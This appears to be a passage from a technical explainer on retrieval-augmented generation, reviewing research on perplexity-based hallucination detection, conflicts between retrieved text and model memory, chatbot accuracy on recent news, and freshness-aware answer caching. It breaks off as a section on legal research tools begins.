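To apply a threshold such as 80%, a system needs an estimate of p. A cheap source is the probabilities that the model assigned to the n word-pieces of its own answer, often summarised as perplexity:

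perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln p_i)

Here p_i is the probability of word-piece i given the question, the retrieved text and the words before it. Perplexity is about 1.1 if every word-piece has a probability of 0.9, and 2 if every one has a probability of 0.5. Low perplexity means the model gave the word-pieces in its own answer high probabilities on average.

*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) tests whether high perplexity identifies answers that the retrieved text does not support. It uses AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported answer has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen supported one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

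In the first test, a model created unsupported answers by making one unsupported change, such as a different name or date. High perplexity identified these answers with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.91 across four small and medium-sized models and two datasets. In the second test, the models answered using only the top-ranked passage, and their answers were judged for support. AUROC fell to 0.285 for Gemma-3-4B on HotpotQA and 0.200 for Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD. Values below 0.5 mean that unsupported answers tended to have lower perplexity than supported ones, so a system that abstained at high perplexity would have withheld a larger share of the supported answers than of the unsupported ones.

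Some of these answers came from memory, with the model filling in a plausible, easily predicted answer when the top passage lacked the decisive fact. In other cases, the model abstained but repeated names from the question that the passage did not mention. The judge counted those responses as unsupported, though a user would hardly call them errors.

With a second passage, AUROC rose to about 0.75 in both cases, and the share of unsupported answers fell by more than half. These were the two most striking reversals. Their exact values are uncertain because each case had 100 answers and only seven of Qwen's were supported. Perplexity was also a weak predictor on RAGTruth, a set of RAG answers labelled by people, where AUROC averaged 0.584.

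The customer who has moved abroad could easily get an answer of this kind. If the retriever returns only the ordinary returns page, the model can copy the sentence about the prepaid bag and would probably give it a high probability, so a perplexity threshold would let it through. A check on whether the page covers every part of the question, including the move abroad, would be more likely to stop it.

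## Whether the answer follows the retrieved text

A generator can also give a wrong answer when the retriever has found the right page. It may write a different figure even though the equipment terms in its input state the £40 fee. If the page is out of date, copying it accurately produces the error.

### When the text is right

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) pairs each of over 1,200 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, with a document that contains the answer. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly from memory and 94.1% with the document. Even on the news questions, which its training data mostly could not cover, the document raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 97.1%.

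Longer answers are harder to check, because the retrieved text may support nine statements but not the tenth. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied text, counts a step as faithful if the text directly supports every claim in it or the claims follow logically from the text. If the terms set a £40 charge for anyone who has left the country, telling a customer in Spain "you will pay £40" is faithful because it follows from the terms. "You have 30 days to pay" is unfaithful if the terms give no deadline.

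RAGTruth, a set of human-labelled RAG answers, marks unsupported text down to the individual words. Jin and colleagues note that unsupported statements were common in its nearly 18,000 answers despite retrieval. FACTS Grounding, one of the tests in Cheng and colleagues' leaderboard, labels whole responses, using language models to judge whether the supplied document supports everything in a response that needs support. The judges also reject responses that don't properly address the request, so a model can't pass by writing something short and safe.

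*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) tested four small models on Wikipedia facts whose references date from after 23 May 2024, so the models could not have learned them. A language model marked the unsupported words in each answer. Llama-2-7B's hallucination rate was 57%. Half of the questions came without the passage needed to answer them, so this figure includes both misreading a passage and answering when the model should have abstained. The researchers then fine-tuned the model together with a small network that predicts which words are unsupported, and the rate fell to 13%.

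Comparable rates for the newest models are harder to find. The 2–3% error rates of the three commercial products described earlier count factual errors in short answers, so they are a poor guide to how often a long answer adds an unsupported detail.

Automated judges can agree closely with people, but how closely depends on the task. When one person checked 100 of the RAGognizer labels, the F1 score was 95.4%. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged answers that were really unsupported and the share of unsupported answers that the judge flagged. On *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of hard search questions, a judge agreed with people on 98% of 100 answers, but it only had to compare a short answer with a reference. The FaithBench summaries described earlier were much harder to judge, even for specialists.

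Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare each name, number and noun phrase in an answer with the closest part of the retrieved text, and score how well the words, meaning and numbers match. They then remove the strongest piece of evidence and score again, assuming that a genuine match will still score well. A detector trained on these scores reached an AUROC of 0.879 on answers from Llama-2-13B. The removal step might lower the £40 fee's score, though, because only one clause in the company's documents mentions the fee.

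### Replacing Germany with Taiwan

A tester can check whether a model answers from the retrieved text or from memory by making the two disagree. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) does this by entity substitution. In one example, the question is "Who did US fight in world war 1?" and the passage describes how the United States declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917. The model answers "Germany". Software then replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout the passage, and the tester repeats the question. The model has followed the text if it now answers "Taiwan", and has probably relied on memory if it still answers "Germany".

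Longpre and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. They define the memorization ratio as

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of altered passages for which the model gives the original answer and p_s the share for which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time and the substitute 50% of the time, M is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. The remaining 30% of its answers match neither.

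A T5 model trained on NQ rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. When trained on questions about news articles, it gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. The edits probably caused some of the answers that matched neither, since human graders found the expected answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

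The memorization ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It was highest on questions like those in the training set and much lower, though still above zero, on questions whose answers had not appeared there. Memory therefore interfered least with novel questions. Confidence was also less informative on novel questions. The model was less confident after the substitution for 74% of training questions but only 64% of questions with new answers, where 50% would mean no relationship between confidence and the substitution.

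The training method explains much of this. Each training question came with a single retrieved passage, which did not always contain the answer, so training could teach the model to answer without it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that FiD, when trained with several passages per question, had a memorization ratio below 3.6% on NQ and 8.5% on TriviaQA. Longpre and colleagues found that training on passages altered with their substitutions nearly eliminated the problem and raised F1, the word-overlap score, by 4–7% on questions from a different dataset.

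### False documents and true ones

Later chat models mostly make the opposite error. Wu and colleagues changed the answer in each ClashEval document by amounts ranging from slight to absurd. They multiplied doses and other numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and altered names, for example from Bob Green to Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface.

The table separates two kinds of conflict. In the first, the model had answered correctly from memory and then received a false document. In the second, it had answered wrongly from memory and then received the true one.

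| Model | False document: adopted it | Kept right answer | Neither | True document: adopted it | Kept wrong answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 90.1% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 86.0% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 79.3% | 4.1% | 16.6% |
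| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% | 10.2% |

All six models rejected a true document only 4–7% of the time, but they gave up a right answer for a false one in 31–63% of cases. Claude Opus adopted about half as many false documents as GPT-4o and accepted true ones just as often, so resisting bad text need not make a model ignore good text. (Elsewhere the paper gives figures half this size for the same errors, apparently because it averages over both kinds of conflict.)

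Across the dataset, models adopted slight errors from retrieved documents more often than large ones. For example, when asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the reference answer is 30 mg. It changed its answer to 30 mg when a document gave that dose, and to 45 mg when a document gave 45 mg, but it did not adopt doses of 3, 12 or 300 mg. The errors that models adopt are therefore likely to be plausible ones, such as an old fee of £40 in place of £55, which users are also less likely to notice.

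Models also relied on the document less when they were more confident in their own answer. For every ten-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its answer from memory, the chance that it followed the document fell by about 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject and model. Wu and colleagues used this to build a simple correction that compares the model's answer from memory with its answer after reading the document. They ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers produced the same way, and kept the answer with the higher rank. Over both kinds of conflict, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it rejected true documents about four times as often as before.

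With four more documents alongside the altered one, GPT-4o adopted the false answer in 38% of cases, down from 58% in the matching single-document run. Claude Opus adopted the false answer in 24% of cases, down from 29%, but it also adopted the true answer less often, in 78% of cases compared with 90%.

The wording of the prompt and the evidence also affects how closely models follow retrieved text. GPT-4 followed the document less when prompted to use reasonable judgement than when prompted to adhere strictly to it. *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that models were more receptive to evidence given in several paraphrases than to evidence that was repeated verbatim or had extra details. Models could therefore be more receptive to a false claim if many websites repeat it in different words.

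The models in ClashEval date from 2024, and the test contains far more errors than an ordinary corpus would. Its percentages describe what happens after a conflict arises, not how often conflicts arise in use.

### When the test rewards the false answer

ClashEval gives credit for the true answer, whatever its source, while *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) gives credit for agreement with the text. As *aiXamine* (2025) describes it, FaithEval has 4,992 question–context pairs of three types. If the text lacks the answer, the model should reply "unknown". If two documents contradict each other, such as by giving a character different names, the model should report the conflict. If the text contradicts common knowledge, as in the subtitle's example that the moon is made of marshmallows, the model should still follow the text.

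*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) reproduces the scores on the third type. Each row compares a smaller model with a larger one from the same family.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 68.5% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3 (mini, medium) | 75.7% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 (9B, 27B) | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| Command R (R, R+) | 69.3% | 73.6% |

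Three of the five larger models followed the text less often than the smaller ones. Ming and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more faithful. GPT-4-turbo scored 41.2%, the lowest of the 17 models listed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.9%. *Copy-Paste* suggests that larger models may rely more on what they have learned. *HalluLens* reports that models often relied on common sense instead.

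GPT-4-turbo's score is bad for some uses but not for others. Most people would want an assistant to reject a web page about a marshmallow moon, but falling back on common sense is an error when someone asks what a novel or a contract contains.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) proposes asking each question twice, once with the key information and once without it. The model has to answer the first time and abstain the second, so it can't do well by always answering or always refusing.

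### Trusting the text or trusting memory

A system that always follows the retrieved text avoids relying on outdated model memory, but it also repeats any errors in the text. Giving the text less weight can help the system ignore hoaxes, but may cause it to miss corrections as well.

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that making a model more factual can make it less faithful to the text it receives.

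ClashEval's figures give a rough idea of when strict obedience pays. Consider only cases in which text and memory disagree and exactly one of them is right, and let a be the share in which the text is right. A system that always follows the text, and reads it without mistakes, is right in a share a of these cases. GPT-4o, left to decide for itself, would be right in

0.903a + 0.327(1 − a)

Following the text gives more right answers than GPT-4o's own judgement when a is above about 0.77, and fewer when a is below that. For Claude Opus, which is better at telling true documents from false ones, the threshold is about 0.86. These values would change with the kinds of error in the documents.

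A broadband company's own pages are probably above either figure. The company wrote them, the model has learned little about its fees, and most conflicts will arise because the model's memory is old or generic. Following the page strictly also makes errors easier to trace, since the company can correct a wrong answer that matches the page by editing the page. However, if nobody has updated the page, the model will repeat its outdated information.

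The open web offers no such assurance. Wu and colleagues mention headlines about a Google search summary that recommended eating rocks or putting glue on pizza, presumably because it drew on mistaken or satirical pages. A model's memory contains enough about rocks and pizza to contradict such advice, so there is a good case for letting its answers depart from unvetted sources.

A model is less able to catch errors in retrieved text when the query is novel, because it has to know something about a subject to notice that a page is wrong. GPT-4o answered less than 9% of ClashEval's news questions correctly from memory. Memory offers little protection against a page that misreports a new price or an appointment made last week. It would be more useful to check a second, independent source, or to name the source in the answer and let the user judge it.

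### Intent-guided decoding

Jin and colleagues let the operator choose whether the model should follow the retrieved text. In strict mode, the prompt tells the model to answer from the supplied text. In truth mode, it warns that the text may be misleading and tells the model to prefer the factually correct answer. They tested five open models on three datasets of false passages and three of true ones.

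The warning alone did not work well. Averaged over the models and the three datasets of false passages, closed-book accuracy was 68%. With a misleading passage and the truth-mode warning, accuracy was 26%, and the models gave the false answer from the passage in 58% of cases.

Their remedy, intent-guided decoding, compares three versions of the model as it writes. One receives the ordinary prompt, one is told to follow the most relevant snippet of the retrieved text, and one receives no retrieved text. This closed-book version runs with three different prompts to show whether its answer is stable.

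1. The system replaces the whole answer with the one from memory if the closed-book runs largely agree, if they favour their own answer over the text's by at least three to one, and if the ordinary run does not prefer the text's answer.
2. Otherwise it adjusts the probability of each word-piece v:

p_final(v) ∝ p_user(v) · (p_text(v) / p_memory(v))^λ

A positive λ pushes the answer toward the retrieved text, and a negative λ pushes it toward the model's memory. When the text and memory versions agree, λ is zero and the answer doesn't change. The size and sign of λ depend on the chosen mode, the confidence of each version and the reliability of its evidence.

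Suppose that, with the altered war passage, the ordinary run gives "Taiwan" a probability of 0.7 and "Germany" 0.3. The text version gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and memory gives 0.1 and 0.9. With λ = −0.5, the correction divides Taiwan's score by 3 and multiplies Germany's by 3. After rescaling, Germany has a probability of 0.79 and Taiwan 0.21.

The table averages the truth-mode scores over each group of three datasets.

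| Model | False passage: closed-book | With passage | With remedy | True passage: with passage | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 70.3 | 17.3 | 65.7 | 84.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.8 | 30.0 | 73.9 | 86.2 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6 | 35.6 | 58.8 | 83.7 | 79.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.3 | 13.4 | 42.6 | 71.9 | 69.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 61.1 | 32.5 | 56.9 | 81.3 | 77.3 |

The method recovered most of the accuracy lost to false passages, though only a little over 60% of it on Mistral-7B. On average, it raised accuracy by about 34 points when the passage was false and lowered it by 3.6 points when the passage was true, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about one passage in ten is false. A company with a well-kept corpus would do better in strict mode. In that mode, the method changed accuracy on true passages by less than four points on every dataset, but it made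 models follow false passages slightly more often.

The gains also depend on questions the models could already answer. One of the three datasets with false passages consists of facts the models recalled 73–93% of the time. If a model has never learned the relevant fact, pushing its output toward memory could replace a correct answer from the passage with a guess.

### Search results that conflict

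The tests so far use deliberately false passages. Pham and colleagues' SealQA uses real questions for which an ordinary web search returns conflicting, outdated or unhelpful pages. One asks for the most recent award that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together. Most search results feature their 2018 Turing Award, but the answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering.

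The larger set, Seal-Hard, has 254 questions. Seal-0 is a subset of 111 questions that five models, including GPT-4.1, failed in all of 10 to 15 attempts, so GPT-4.1's zeros in the table result from how the questions were chosen.

| Model | Seal-0, no search | Seal-0, search | Seal-Hard, no search | Seal-Hard, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.3% | 43.2% | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3% | 41.4% | 16.9% | 60.2% |
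| o3 | n/a | 14.4% | n/a | 32.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4% | 1.8% | 22.4% | 11.0% |

Search helped GPT-5 a great deal, but Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions and cannot rule out that it found them online. GPT-5 is also the newest model they tested, and later models may do better.

Adding search results to DeepSeek-R1's prompt halved its accuracy on Seal-Hard. Pham and colleagues pasted in the results from Google, so R1 did not run its own searches. Accuracy fell most on questions whose answers never change, where R1's memory was most useful, dropping from 32.9% to 15.2%. It rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%, on questions whose answers change within a year.

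Poor search results are only part of the difficulty. When given only a page that contained or implied the answer, GPT-4.1 got 48.0% of Seal-Hard right and DeepSeek-R1 got 49.2%. Many of the questions require counting, comparison or a careful reading of a table. Five researchers with 15 minutes per question and unlimited use of Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions, and o3 scored 28.0% on the same questions.

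Irrelevant pages lowered accuracy, especially for weaker models. With the right page placed first and 12 misleading pages after it, GPT-4o mini answered 24.0% of questions correctly. With 30 misleading pages, it answered 3.9% correctly. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%.

Extra reasoning did not reliably help. OpenAI's reasoning models can run at low, medium or high effort, and they write more intermediate text at higher levels. On Seal-0, o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% at the three levels; o4-mini scored 6.3%, 5.4% and 4.5%; and o3-mini scored 1.8%, 2.7% and 1.8%. GPT-5 also did not improve steadily. Pham and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning gives misleading material more chances to influence the answer. But Seal-0 has 111 questions, so o4-mini's decline amounts to only two questions, and the scores are better evidence that extra effort failed to help than that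 it did harm.

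## Questions about recent events

A question can become novel when events change its answer, even if its wording stays the same. For years, the correct answer to "Who is the Pope?" was Francis. He died in April 2025, and the answer became Leo XIV that May.

An answer to "Who is the pope?" stored before Francis died still names him, and so does a model that was trained on text from 2024 and has no retrieval. An assistant with search can answer correctly, but only if it runs a search, finds a page written after his successor was elected, and bases its answer on that page.

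The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), published by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, gives real examples of failure at the last two steps. In May 2025, ChatGPT contradicted its source by naming Francis as the current Pope, although the page it cited had the correct information about Leo XIV. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, accurately used a source that was out of date. Relying on a 2023 news story, it answered that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, but Sweden had joined in 2024 and NATO now had 32 members.

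### FreshQA

In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) measured how much search helps with facts that change. Their FreshQA test has 500 questions in four equal groups. The answers in the first group never change, those in the second change over several years, and those in the third change within a year or so. The fourth group consists of questions with false premises, such as which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play. Under the strict scoring, a response is wrong if it contains any false or outdated statement.

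In April 2023, GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, scored 28.6% without search and 75.6% with Google results in its prompt. The gain was largest on questions whose answers change over several years, where the score rose from 4.0% to 77.6%. On questions whose answers change within a year, it rose from 12.0% to 59.2%. Many of the failures without search were refusals. GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of the fastest-changing questions, and the scoring gives no credit for abstaining.

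Search also raised GPT-4's score on questions with false premises from 33.9% to 71.0%. Adding an instruction to check the premise before answering raised it to 77.4% but lowered the score on valid questions by about three points. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the same instruction raised the score on false premises from 36.3% to 59.7% but lowered the score on valid questions from 62.5% to 27.1%.

### Six chatbots and the day's news

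Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested newer assistants on events that none of them could have learned about in training. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected articles from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish news services and used Gemini 3 Flash to turn them into 150 multiple-choice questions, 25 in each language. The wrong options included figures close to the correct ones and misattributed statements. One question was about when and where a Lamborghini had crashed in the Indian city of Kanpur.

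Six chatbots answered the same questions in parallel, with web search available. The table shows the percentage they got right.

| Model | English | French | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.7 |
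| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 69.0 |

Four of the six models scored above 90% on questions about news that was usually less than a day old. Gemini 3 Flash's narrow lead means little, because it also wrote the questions. All four companies have since released newer models.

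Search accounts for much of these scores. On the English questions, models that scored 89–97% with search scored 51–61% without it. Random guessing would score 20%, so even without search the models could often pick a likely option from what they already knew about a continuing story.

The answer options also raise accuracy when search is on. On one day in April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without options. Accuracy averaged 86.9% with them and about 71% without them. Without options, Grok 4's accuracy fell by 13 points and GPT-4o mini's by 22. The graders, three language models, also marked replies such as "I could not find" as incorrect, so the roughly 29% marked incorrect includes some abstentions as well as false answers. In the main test, the models had no option to abstain.

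### Finding the article and reading it

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 errors in the main test by cause. Retrieval problems accounted for 71.5%. The chatbot found nothing useful in 38.8% of the errors, and in another 32.7% it found a page on the right topic with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the correct page. In 8.2%, the model overrode the page with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs, and 9.2% were formatting faults in replies that had the right information.

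Retrieval errors account for about 8.5% of all 12,600 answers, and misreadings for 0.4%. The three labelling models gave the same label to only 54.5% of the errors, so the exact split is uncertain, but the gap is wide enough that retrieval errors still outnumber misreadings. The chatbot also writes the search query and chooses among the results, so the search engine is not always the cause of a retrieval error.

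Most of the BBC questions ask for one detail from one article, so nearly all of the difficulty is in finding the article. On SealQA, by contrast, models often failed even when they had the right page.

Hindi questions had the lowest accuracy for every model, averaging 79.3% compared with 88.9–91.3% for the other languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often led them to English pages, and English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions. In one case, the BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English sources gave 10–12%. Chatbots that answered from the English sources were marked wrong, though a user might reasonably call that a disagreement between sources.

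Some of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, which were harder in every language. Suzgun and colleagues also sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English results. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within 2.4 points of English, so the problem does not affect every non-English language.

The BBC is also an unusual test source because search engines index it well but it restricts AI companies' use of its pages. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, so other sites must have carried most of the facts. Questions about a local story that only one small website reported would probably be harder.

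### Questions with a false detail

Users often misremember the news. To imitate such mistakes, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of 100 English questions from four days and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". For example, an article gave a research group's estimate that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question credited the estimate to the Heritage Foundation instead, so the correct answer was the sixth option, although 53% was still listed.

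Four models that had scored 88–96% on the ordinary questions did much worse on these. In the table, "noticed" means that the model flagged or corrected the false detail in its written reasoning.

| Model | Noticed the false detail | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Claude often identified the mistake in its reasoning but still chose a wrong option, while Grok often chose correctly without mentioning the mistake. In an ordinary chat, a warning that the question contains an error may be more useful than the final choice, so Claude's 46% probably understates how well it would help a user who read its reasoning.

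The BBC test is very different from FreshQA's false-premise questions, so GPT-5's 19% on the first does not show a steep decline from GPT-4's 71.0% on the second. For FreshQA's question about Djokovic in Melbourne, a search quickly brings up the news that he could not play. In the BBC test, a search brings up an article that matches the question in all but one detail, and the figure from that article is among the answer options. These questions were designed to mislead, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a user's accidental mistake misleads a chatbot.

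### When the assistant does not search

An assistant can also fail before retrieval starts. The United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several assistants about it. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied it and suggested that any such claims probably came from misinformation. (CJR is the *Columbia Journalism Review*.)

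*Wired* attributed the errors to old training data, which for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR attributes the difference to whether ChatGPT searched. A search takes time and computing power, so assistants use automated rules to decide which questions need one, and the companies do not disclose these rules. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", and CJR explains that this led the system to use less computation on the answer.

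These are single replies, so they show that the failure occurs but not how often. Citation rates are a rough clue. In the BBC test, 84.7% to 98.3% of responses cited at least one web page, depending on the model. Search rates may differ, because a model can search without citing anything. Unlike a user who just types "was Maduro captured?", the test's prompts also gave the date and asked for sources, which may have encouraged the models to search.

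Without a search, a model has no good way to distinguish a recent event from a false premise, because both conflict with what it learned in training. Training a model to challenge false premises could make it deny more real events, unless it also searches before challenging a premise. Replying that it cannot verify the event is safer than denying it.

Anthropic takes that approach in its published instructions for Claude. Suzgun and colleagues report that the company gives Claude the date when its knowledge ends and tells it to say that it often can't know about later events. xAI tells Grok in its published instructions that its knowledge is continuously updated, with no strict cutoff. Nobody has isolated the effect of either wording. In the BBC test, Grok did very well with search on, but with search off its errors on the 25 daily English questions rose from 0.8 to 12.2, the largest increase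 of any model.

### Bad sources and wrong facts

Some widely reported figures on AI and news count false statements and faulty citations together. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found that 45% of answers had at least one "significant" issue. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions. The answers came from the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025.

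Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. This category covers missing sources, citations that do not support the claim, and claims about sources that a reader cannot verify. Significant accuracy problems, including altered quotations, affected 20%. At least 25% of answers had another significant issue but no significant accuracy problem.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
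|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's overall rate is twice that of the next assistant almost entirely because of sourcing. The test was unusually demanding on sourcing because each prompt asked the assistant to use one broadcaster's material where possible. Search Engine Journal reports that many broadcasters lifted their usual blocks on AI access for the test, so blocked pages are unlikely to explain most of the faults. The broadcasters were also judging the use of their own work, and the report calls for publishers to have more control over that use.

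Leaving sourcing aside, questions about fast-moving stories were among the hardest to answer. Significant issues affected 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 14% of answers about where Elon Musk comes from. Recency was not the only difficulty, since 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" also had significant issues.

The assistants seem to have improved during 2025. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in its first study, published in February, to 37% in this one. Suzgun and colleagues later found an average accuracy of 88%, but they counted correct choices regardless of which page the chatbot cited, so that figure doesn't show whether sourcing has improved too.

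### When a stored answer expires

Stored answers do not update when the news changes, so caches usually give each entry an expiry time. If that time is too long, users get outdated answers, and if it is too short, the system repeats searches unnecessarily.

Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, set the time from how quickly web pages change. The cache error budgets described earlier limit how often a stored answer fails to fit a new question. FreshCache, their system, adds a limit on the estimated risk that the answer is out of date. It sorts questions into five classes, from timeless to real-time, and gives each a half-life h, fitted to changes in web pages over a week. For a stored answer of age t,

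P(stale) = 1 − 2^(−1.5·t/h)

The factor of 1.5 reflects the assumption that answers go out of date faster than individual pages. FreshCache returns the stored answer only if this probability is at most 10%. Solving for t gives a maximum age of about a tenth of the half-life. The last column below comes from that calculation, not from the study.

| Class of question | Half-life | Oldest answer FreshCache would return |
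|---|---|---|
| Timeless | 22 days | about 53 hours |
| Slow-changing | 16 days | about 39 hours |
| Medium | 15 hours | about 90 minutes |
| Fast-changing | 3 hours | about 18 minutes |

FreshCache never stores answers to real-time questions, such as those about traffic. When a stored answer is too old, the system may reuse its stored list of web pages instead of searching again. It then fetches those pages again and writes a new answer.

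Mansoor and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 31,201 queries and stored material that was a day old. FreshCache avoided 98% of searches, and 3.3% of its cache hits relied on a page that had since changed. An ordinary cache with a fixed expiry time for each class avoided 72% of searches, and 14.9% of its hits relied on a changed page. vCache, which ignores age, avoided 47% of searches, and 7.2% of its hits relied on a changed page. A learned version of FreshCache, which also considers the website and the type of answer, avoided 97% of searches, and 0.1% of its hits relied on a changed page. It returned a stored answer for only about 13% of queries, so most of the avoided searches came from reusing lists of pages.

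A small language model judged that only 34.3% of page changes would make the stored answer wrong. The measure does not count cases where the cache returns the answer to a different question. FreshCache accepts matches with a similarity as low as 0.40, far below the thresholds of other caches, and relies on comparing names to tell different questions apart. That check blocked 15 of 20 deliberately confusing pairs.

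When the rule uses only half-lives, the risk depends only on a question's class and the answer's age, so for stored answers the rule amounts to a fixed expiry time for each class. Mansoor and colleagues also tested FreshCache's design with the half-lives as expiry times, and 23.1% of hits relied on changed pages. Those times are roughly ten times longer than the limits in the table, which probably explains much of the difference in results between the rule and this test.

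The 10% limit applies to an estimate, which can be badly wrong on unfamiliar queries, so more than 10% of answers may be out of date. On two outside question sets, the learned version found far fewer answers it could reuse, and Mansoor and colleagues recommend the simpler half-life version there. Some of the fastest-changing pages, such as live scoreboards, blocked their crawler, so the fitted half-lives may be too long for that class.

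Averages also hide the effect of a sudden event. If FreshCache classed "Who is the Pope?" as slow-changing, an answer stored an hour before Francis died could remain in use for another 38 hours. Far more people than usual would ask during those hours, and everyone who got the stored answer would be misinformed.

The broadband company can keep its stored answers current more easily than a cache for the open web can, because it decides when its fee changes. FreshCache records which pages each answer came from. If the company kept a similar record, it could delete every answer based on the equipment terms as soon as it raised the fee to £55, including answers stored under paraphrased questions that nobody remembered.

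## Long answers with citations: legal tools and search assistants

A lawyer who asks a research tool a question usually wants several paragraphs, with a case or statute cited for each point. One sentence in such an answer may be false, while another may be true but cite an irrelevant case. Test questions that call for a single fact cannot measure this mix of errors.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial RAG tools that write such answers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. The first two search large databases of cases, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. For comparison, the team also put the questions to GPT-4 without documents. They ran the tests between March and May 2024, so the results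 describe early versions of the products.

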